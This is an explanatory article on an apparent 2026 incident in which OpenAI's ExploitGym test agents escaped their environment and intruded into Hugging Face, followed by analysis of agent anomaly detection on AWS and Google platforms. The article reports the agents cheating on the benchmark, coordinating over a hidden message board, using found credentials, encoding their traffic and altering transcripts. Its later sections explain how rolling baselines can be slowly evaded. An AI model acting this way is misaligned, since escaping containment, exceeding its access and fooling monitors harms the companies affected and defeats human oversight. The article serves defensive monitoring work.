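In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their isolated test environment. They used credentials they had found exposed on the internet to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. Both companies had signs of trouble before they understood what was happening, and some people at OpenAI had seen one of these signs more than six weeks before the intrusion.

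### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's test agents downloaded software from a package server, an internal store of programs. In May, some agents began leaving notes for each other in files on this server. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent communicating this way and using internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's report does not describe a response.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

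OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the alert may have looked harmless because the agents were taking a hacking test. They were supposed to look for weaknesses, so a baseline of their normal behaviour would include port sweeps. The target of a sweep is better evidence than the sweep itself, because an agent's ordinary work includes sweeping the machine the test assigns to it but not the company's research network.

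The third warning was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents sent so many requests that the package server became unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert the next day, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. The agents had by then held that access for eight days. The high volume could have been measured during that time, but nobody responded to it until the server failed.

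OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents again reached a public website. Responders had identified the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI had therefore dealt with flaws in the server but left the agents' cooperation largely unexamined.

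The full response began with an alert at 12:03 on 19 July about unusual requests concerning identities and permissions, made under the package server's roles. The agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

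### 17,613 actions in five days

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
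| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

The counts add up to 17,613, the same total as in Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). Saturday accounts for 44% of the actions, and the whole weekend for 66%.

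However, Hugging Face could not have watched these numbers rise. The company reconstructed the actions from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from an outside server while stopping the intrusion, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, so many of the 4,914 actions of the first two days probably left no trace in the company's own logs. Hugging Face would therefore have had much less activity to compare against a volume baseline than the table suggests.

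Failed requests may have been a better early signal. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days, but nobody reacted. Security software often labels a blocked attempt as informational rather than as a threat, because the defence worked. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but a long series means that somebody is still looking for a way in.

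The agents also left a clear timing pattern. On the Hugging Face servers they controlled, they ran a program that fetched a file of commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day if it ran without interruption. The file was in a public dataset on Hugging Face. These servers exist to process datasets, so reading one would not look unusual, but fetching the same file at a fixed interval probably would. A check for regular gaps between requests could have detected the program without examining the file's contents.

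The agents had encoded much of their traffic, which would have made it harder to read. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Such encoding would also weaken content-based detectors such as Zavrak's.

### How weak signals add up

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model with helping to detect the attack. The model sorts records from the company's security tools to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't explain how the model weighs the signals, but simple odds show why correlating them helps.

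*17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* ("Why didn't 17,000 actions wake the engineer on call?"; knightmare, 2026) describes a hypothetical case involving four separate systems. One records a connection to an unfamiliar destination, another a short-lived program reading a credential, the third a rare use of a token, and the fourth a new process on a computer. Each event could easily be harmless.

Suppose that one server in 10,000 is under attack on a given day, and that each of these events is ten times as likely on an attacked server as on a healthy one. If the events are otherwise independent,

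odds of an attack = prior odds × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10

With one event, the odds are about 1 to 1,000, so waking an engineer would usually be a waste. All four together raise the odds to about even, which justifies a call in the middle of the night even though no single event has become more serious.

A software release can cause all four events on a healthy server, and multiplying the factors then exaggerates the danger. A language model may help because it can process records in different formats and take account of a planned release, but related events still have to be linked. Network addresses were unreliable for this because the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). knightmare recommends giving the records of each task a common identifier, much as Salesforce had to link its logs to users and agents.

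Hugging Face had difficulty turning these signals into an urgent alert. According to noze, several layers of its security system produced signals, but the company did not raise their severity as it should have, and the signals were not combined during the attack. This seems to contradict the disclosure's statement that correlation revealed the compromise. knightmare's account could reconcile the two, because it describes tools that linked some of the signals but did not escalate them to the engineer on call.

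If so, a likely weakness was that the system rated each event's severity separately. Four low-severity events would then stay low in the queue, even though the combination was alarming. A system can avoid this by rating the severity of the group as a whole, but it also has to limit how often ordinary releases produce such groups.

Language models were more clearly useful after Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion. Analysis agents read more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, a task that would normally take days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. The refusals hampered the investigation but didn't cause the missed escalation, which had happened earlier.

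### When each company understood

Whether anomaly detection worked depends on which stage is meant, because the stages happened on considerably different dates. A signal is evidence in a log, and an alert brings it to somebody's attention. That person then has to interpret it correctly and contain the activity.

| Stage | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | By about 26 May | By 11 July |
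| Alert | 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | By 13 July |
| Correct interpretation | 20 July | The intrusion by 13 July, its source on 20 July |
| Containment | Package server on 5 July, evaluations from 19 July | 13 July |

The agents first obtained data from a production server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, before their last recovered action at 14:14, so they had access for less than 58 hours. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on Monday.

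Detection was quick by the usual standards. For 2024, Mandiant reported a median detection time of ten days among victims who discovered a breach themselves, and Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft only from other companies. Hugging Face appears to have found the intrusion with its own tools, which makes this incident the best evidence so far that behavioural detection can expose an attack in progress.

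It did not prevent the theft, though. By Sunday evening, the agents had downloaded a private 731-megabyte file, and early on Monday they copied source code. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with the hacking benchmarks. The company can't claim to have caused all of the fall in activity after Saturday either, because many of the agents' runs ended early on Sunday for reasons outside investigators could not establish.

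OpenAI's main failure was in interpretation. The staff who responded to the 27 June alert correctly identified the evaluation and the message board but underestimated the danger. A more sensitive detector would only have given them information they already had. Twenty-three days after that alert, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked another company.

The public disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous system that appeared to use a security-research framework and many short-lived sandboxes, but the attack was not immediately linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was at risk.

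On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intruder took them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised from this match that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. By comparing a few credentials and server names, the companies connected the incidents faster than either could have done alone.

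OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary evaluations.

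### Saturday's alerts and Monday's staff

The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday. OpenAI's port-sweep alert and server outage also fell on Saturdays, and its alert of 19 July fell on a Sunday. There is no sign that the agents chose weekends to avoid attention. More agents joined the message board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and they worked for as long as their runs lasted.

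A baseline of normal hours has little value for such agents, as for integrations. The hour when an alert arrives still matters, because people have to respond to it. If responders work only from nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours, and 76% of alerts that arrive at random times will come outside those hours. Those alerts will wait 20 hours on average, and one that arrives just after five on Friday will wait 64.

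The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. If an alert had arrived when they first obtained production data, a team that returned at 09:00 UTC on Monday would have read it 52 hours later, after the agents had copied most of what they are known to have taken. Even an alert that took six hours to compute could have helped on Saturday, before the agents ran their first command at 16:07, if someone had been available to act on it.

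Hugging Face has therefore changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should remove the weekend delay, but only for signals the system classifies as severe. The new alerting might not have paged anyone about the same weak signals if they had still been rated low severity.

OpenAI's experience also shows that having staff available is not enough. Its on-call staff assessed the port sweep on a Saturday and let the run continue. Under its new rules for the reasoning monitor, OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes. Teams that are paged then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

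If that rule had covered the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI should have paused the agents by 13:03, before they began reading the stored secrets at 14:43. The rule will also interrupt legitimate research, but stopping an evaluation for an hour usually does far less harm than locking a doctor out of medical records, so OpenAI can accept lower precision than a hospital could.

### Many agents behind one credential

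Many of the research workloads had used the same credential for the package server. If the credential is the only identity in the log, their requests merge into one history, and it is impossible to build a separate baseline for each agent.

In a hypothetical account shared by 1,000 agents, each agent sends an average of 50 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20. If one agent sends 1,000 requests in a day, its z-score against its own baseline is (1,000 − 50) / 20, or 47.5. The whole account averages 50,000 requests a day, and if the agents act independently, its standard deviation is 20 × √1,000, or about 632. The same 950 extra requests therefore give the account a z-score of only 1.5. If the number of running agents also varies by a tenth from day to day, the account's standard deviation rises to at least 5,000 and its z-score falls to about 0.2.

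New request shapes also become less informative. Once one agent has used an unfamiliar request, it is in the shared history, and a lookup will not flag the next agent that copies it. The agents in this case shared methods on the message board, so copying was common.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage, but this did not give each agent its own identity. According to Willison, the message board that agents started on 8 July used a part of the package server that required no sign-in. An analyst would have needed another field, such as the address of each sandbox, to tell the agents apart.

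The best figures on the scale come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The review found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the new board by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It did not examine how OpenAI had handled its alerts, so the account of who knew what in June and early July relies on OpenAI's own report.

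Separate credentials would have made these agents easier to distinguish, but most would still have had little history. An agent that starts on 8 July and ends on 12 July never completes a 14-day warm-up period. A shared baseline for all agents with the same task is the natural substitute, but it is less reliable when hundreds of them misbehave together. Google's Facade, for example, discards unusual accesses that several similar employees share, and the same rule could have hidden these agents' attack.

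A fixed rule would have suited the package server better. Installing software mostly means downloading files, but the agents wrote messages by creating directories with the text as their names. The first successful request to create a directory on the new board came at 16:01 on 8 July, two and a half days before the agents obtained data from Hugging Face. A rule against such requests would have needed no history and no way to tell agents apart. But this rule is much easier to think of afterwards, and OpenAI had already restricted some types of request but not this one.

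Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, which is a problem for detectors that rely on an agent's own record of its tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts in the review contained small alterations of this kind. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors, but those logs may be different records from the transcripts in the review. Either way, it is safer to check an agent's transcript against the log of the server that received its requests. A separate credential for each run would let an investigator match the two.

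## When an agent's job legitimately changes: monitoring on Amazon's and Google's platforms

An agent with its own credential and months of history can still trigger false alarms when its owner gives it new work. Suppose a software company's agent answers customers' support questions, and the head of support then asks it to prepare quarterly reports as well. It now collects figures every night for those reports.

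| Signal | Support only | Support and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2,000 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 300 | 8,000 rows a day |
| Timing | 08:00 to 20:00 | Also 02:00 to 03:00 |
| Query shape | One customer's tickets | Joins of tickets, contracts and invoices |

A join is a query that combines rows from several tables. On the first day of the new job, all three signals raise an alert because the z-score for volume is (8,000 − 2,000) / 300 = 20, the agent has no past activity at that hour, and the joins are new.

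The log would look the same if, without the head of support knowing, a colleague in sales had borrowed the agent to find customers who might pay more. It would also look the same if an attacker had hidden an instruction in a support ticket to make the agent collect invoices. The agent runs the same queries in each case because the head of support, the colleague and the attacker all want the same data.

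### Evidence outside the query log

The company needs other records to tell these cases apart. The table shows what an investigator would probably find.

| Evidence | Approved by the owner | Borrowed by a colleague | Redirected by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change record | An entry for the reports | None | None |
| Prompt and model version | New instructions, dated before the first report | No change | No change |
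| Requesting user | The owner, or a schedule the owner set up | Somebody in sales | A customer, or an employee who asked for something else |
| Data's destination | The folder named in the change record | The colleague's own files | Usually somewhere outside the company |

*How to Tell If Your AI Agent Has Been Compromised* (Hirschberg, 2026), an article from ARMO, which sells monitoring for AI agents, suggests two tests for such cases. One is whether the unusual event belongs to a chain that runs from some input, through a query, to data leaving the system. The other is whether a deployment, such as a new tool, a revised prompt or a newer model, explains the change.

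The chain test doesn't help much here, because an approved report also goes from request to query to delivery. The deployment test is more useful, provided the record matches the behaviour in detail. Hirschberg warns that an attacker can act during a release, so matching dates aren't enough. An entry for "nightly reports from tickets, contracts and invoices" would explain the new joins, but not a read of the payroll table on the same night.

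A missing record is weaker evidence of an attack than the article suggests. The colleague in sales could borrow the agent by typing a request, without deploying anything. One of Hirschberg's examples of innocent activity, a spike in database reads caused by a large customer ticket, doesn't involve a deployment either.

The value of the test depends on how many legitimate changes the company records. Suppose its agents' jobs legitimately change 200 times a year and attackers redirect two agents. If the company records 90% of the legitimate changes, 20 have no record, and 2 of the 22 unexplained changes (9%) are attacks. If it records 99%, 2 of the 4 unexplained changes (50%) are attacks. Better record-keeping can therefore greatly improve precision without any change to the detector.

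It is easy to check who made a request if the log identifies the user. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), the platform has included a user ID in agents' logs since 27 May for customers who log prompts and responses. The ID can mislead in the attacker's case, though, because the agent may have read the malicious ticket while working for an honest employee.

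The destination can also be inconclusive. Hirschberg points out that a redirected agent can send data out through its own email tool, which it has permission to use. An investigator then has to check who received the message and how much data it contained.

### Amazon's guidance for agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends measuring different things for different agents. For a support agent, the examples in its *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* are the number of emails the agent sends and how often it retrieves data across customers. For a coding agent, they are code commits and commands, and for a data-analysis agent, query volume and joins across tables.

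The support agent in the example now also does data analysis. If the company had followed only the suggestions for support agents, it would see more retrievals across customers but wouldn't be counting joins. The company therefore needs to review its list of measurements whenever the agent's job changes, even if the baselines update automatically.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then switching to a rolling baseline, which drops old days as it adds new ones. AWS suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen on the day of deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

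AWS recommends its monitoring service, CloudWatch, for this. CloudWatch draws a band of expected values around each measurement and raises an alarm when a value leaves the band. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* explains that the model allows for hourly, daily and weekly patterns and trains on up to two weeks of data. A company that wants a monthly window would therefore need to calculate it some other way. Two weeks is also too short for work that follows a quarterly cycle.

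AWS routes anomalies by type. Performance problems go to an automated investigation, changes in behaviour go to a person for review, and anything relevant to security goes straight to the responders. This should reduce alert fatigue, but the nightly joins could be either a change in behaviour or a security problem, and the company can't tell which until it knows who asked for them. A quick automatic search of the change record, before the alert goes to anyone, would settle many such cases.

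For severe anomalies, AWS recommends an automatic quarantine in a fixed order:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a policy that denies every request, while keeping the role itself as evidence.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a fallback.

AWS warns against stopping only the agent's process, because somebody could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. It also recommends that more than one person approve putting the agent back into service. In the attacker's case, those people should first remove the malicious ticket, or the agent may read it again and follow the same instruction.

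If the reports were legitimate, a quarantine would also stop the agent from answering customers. The fallback, which might pass their questions to human staff, limits this harm. A milder first response would be to revoke only the agent's access to contracts and invoices, which would stop the reports while support continued.

### Seven days or twenty-eight

A rolling baseline has to accept new work without also accepting misuse. Suppose the detector calculates each day's z-score from the mean of the previous *w* days and a fixed standard deviation σ, and raises an alert above 3. The new job adds *D* rows a day. Once the agent has done it for *k* days, *k* of the *w* days in the window are at the new level and the mean has risen by *kD/w*. The next day's score is then

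z = (D / σ) × (1 − k / w)

With *D* = 6,000 and σ = 300, the score starts at 20 and falls steadily as the window fills. It drops below 3 after six days with a 7-day window and after 24 days with a 28-day window.

Now suppose that the reporting job doesn't exist, and that an attacker makes the agent read *g* more rows each day than the day before. Once this has gone on for *w* days, the mean lags behind today's count by (*w* + 1)/2 days' worth of increases, which gives

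z = g(w + 1) / 2σ

This formula does not depend on how long the misuse has lasted, so if *g* is small enough to avoid an alert at first, the attacker can continue indefinitely.

| Result | 7-day window | 28-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Days of alerts after the approved change | 6 | 24 |
| Largest daily increase that keeps the score at 3 or below | 225 rows | 62 rows |
| Extra rows read in 90 days at a third of that increase | 307,000 | 85,000 |

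The first two rows of results ignore ordinary variation, which would put an attacker who made the largest increase above the limit on about half of all days. The last row describes a more careful attacker, who would trigger only two or three alerts in 90 days if daily counts are normally distributed. With the 7-day window, the agent would by the end of those 90 days be reading 6,750 more rows a day than at the start. The reporting job was a smaller change but caused six alerts in a row.

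The longer window is better at detecting slow misuse, but it produces 24 alerts about a single approved change. An analyst who has checked the first alert will learn little from the other 23, and may stop reading alerts about this agent and miss one caused by real misuse.

Recalculating the standard deviation from the same window makes the baseline adapt faster still, because a sudden jump then widens the normal range as well as shifting its centre. In the example, the approved change would then trigger one alert with the 7-day window and three with the 28-day window. One alert is enough if someone investigates it, but if they miss it, the 7-day window won't produce another for that change.

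An example formula of this kind from AWS sets the upper limit at the median plus three standard deviations over the past 60 minutes. With one reading a minute, a large and lasting jump would exceed that limit for only about eight minutes, even if the new activity continued. The example counts requests for advertisements, where adapting this quickly may be fine, but the formula would be a poor choice for detecting a redirected agent.

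CloudWatch also lets customers choose how fast its own model adapts (FAST, NORMAL or SLOW). AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* says that faster adaptation raises the chance that the model "treats a real, lasting change as normal". An AWS article on operations describes it as an advantage that the model follows slow, long-term trends, since nobody has to adjust the alarm by hand. This helps when a website's traffic is growing, but the model could also adapt to slow theft and treat it as normal.

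### Google's three layers

Google instead uses software to analyze the unusual sessions and work out what the agent was doing. It announced this product, Agent Anomaly Detection, at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. The product works alongside an older one that looks for plainly malicious activity, such as connections to known bad addresses.

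Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical tests and small machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions with little computation. The second analyzes those sessions, classifies whether they are a threat and produces an explanation in plain language. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

This saves a lot of computation, but the later layers can't find misuse in sessions the first layer didn't select. Suppose the first layer selects 80% of misused sessions and 2% of legitimate ones, and the later layers confirm 90% of the misused sessions they receive and wrongly confirm 5% of the legitimate ones. Recall is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. Even perfect later layers could not raise recall above 80%. If the first layer relies on a rolling baseline, it may also miss slow misuse.

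The product covers five categories of threat. The support agent could fall into any of them.

| Category | What it includes | How the support agent might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Unsafe or unintended use of tools, including through prompt injection | A ticket makes it read invoices |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Actions that exploit borrowed trust or permissions | A colleague uses it to read invoices that the colleague can't open |
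| Cascading failures | Endless loops, repeated retries and faults that spread | A failed report query repeats all night |
| Rogue agents | Departures from the agent's declared role or instructions | It writes reports although its instructions mention only support |
| Resource exhaustion | Excessive use of computing power, model tokens or bandwidth | The reports multiply its running costs |

The approved job could therefore look like the work of a rogue agent if the head of support requested it in conversation and nobody updated the agent's instructions. Reading the session would still help, because the prompt would contain the request for a report. But the session may not show whether the person who asked was authorized to do so.

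The analysis needs the text of prompts and responses, which Salesforce's detector doesn't use. Google Cloud also requires that the agent run on Google's Agent Runtime, be built with version 1.2 or later of a Google toolkit for Python, and have its logs and traces in US storage in the same region. Companies that have to keep such records in Europe therefore can't use the analysis. A customer must switch it on for each agent. Because it runs after the activity is recorded, it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't block a tool call.

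Customers have to request access through a form. Google Cloud's release notes for August to November 2026 don't announce a general release. Its overview gives no precision, recall or false-alarm rate, so there is no public basis for comparing the product with the detectors that researchers have tested.

### Resetting, comparing and declaring

The simplest way to stop the 24 alerts is to reset the baseline once the owner has approved the change, but this starts a new warm-up period, as it does when an employee changes roles. Resetting only the measurements that the change should affect is safer. The reports justify more rows, later hours and three joined tables, but the old baseline for email recipients should stay.

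AWS advises CloudWatch customers who get false alarms after a sudden change to delete the detector and create a new one, which retrains the model. But the model trains on the measurement's past values, so a detector created the morning after the change would probably learn mostly the old job. Customers can exclude the days before the change from training, which should solve this once enough days of the new job have accumulated.

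If the company has similar agents, it can avoid the wait by comparing the agent with them. A second reporting agent, for example, would show how many rows such work normally needs. Google Cloud offers a related option in preview, which keeps fixed revisions of an agent and splits requests between them. A company could send a tenth of its support questions to the new revision and compare the two on the same day, so that a busy Monday would affect both equally. The comparison would show whether the new instructions had changed how the agent handles support, but it would not reveal an attack that reached both revisions through the same document.

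The best way to catch gradual misuse is to keep the last approved baseline as a fixed reference alongside the rolling one, and to change it only when somebody approves new work. In the example, the careful attacker's extra rows would exceed the limit of 900 on day 13 if the increase was chosen to evade the 7-day window, and on day 44 if it was chosen to evade the 28-day window. Legitimate growth would eventually exceed the limit too. If the number of support questions rose by 5% a month, the agent would pass the limit in the eighth month, so a quarterly review should prevent most of these false alarms.

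The last remedy is to declare in advance what the agent may do. Google Cloud's semantic governance policies, released in preview on 29 June 2026, let an owner write rules in plain English. The software checks each proposed tool call against those rules and against what the user asked for. An owner might write that the support agent may read invoices only for the quarterly report and may save the report only in the finance folder. A test mode records the verdicts without blocking anything, so the owner could see how often a new rule would stop legitimate work.

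Such a rule needs no history, and it can stop the first bad call instead of reporting it later. Since October, customers have been able to turn off the comparison with the user's request, but Google Cloud warns that this weakens protection against prompt injection. The comparison wouldn't stop the colleague in sales, who really did ask for the invoices. That case needs a rule about who may request reports. The rules also wouldn't limit an attacker who wanted only the data the reports already use and could collect it from the finance folder.

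The company might best avoid this problem by building a second agent for the reports. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends designing agents for specific tasks and giving them only the permissions they need. The support agent would keep its old baseline and never need access to invoices. The reporting agent would start with a narrow job that is easy to describe. If the company prefers one agent, a declared list of tasks and a fixed reference would cover more of the risk than any choice of rolling window.

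### A survey on defining normal behaviour

All these remedies require someone to know what the agent is supposed to do, and many companies are unsure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports a November survey sponsored by Abnormal AI, which sells security software that learns normal behaviour. Nearly half of the security professionals surveyed said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

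The survey's sponsor has an interest in showing demand for its products, and the answers are somewhat inconsistent. About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as agents and integrations, than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for people's sign-ins, and only about half kept them for agents. Some respondents may have meant that programs are more predictable, but others may have overrated their defences.

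In interviews, a security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent was responsible. A healthcare security leader described authorised people who use a system several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. When such a person returns, a 28-day window contains no earlier activity to compare with. The same would be true of an agent that runs once a quarter to write a report.
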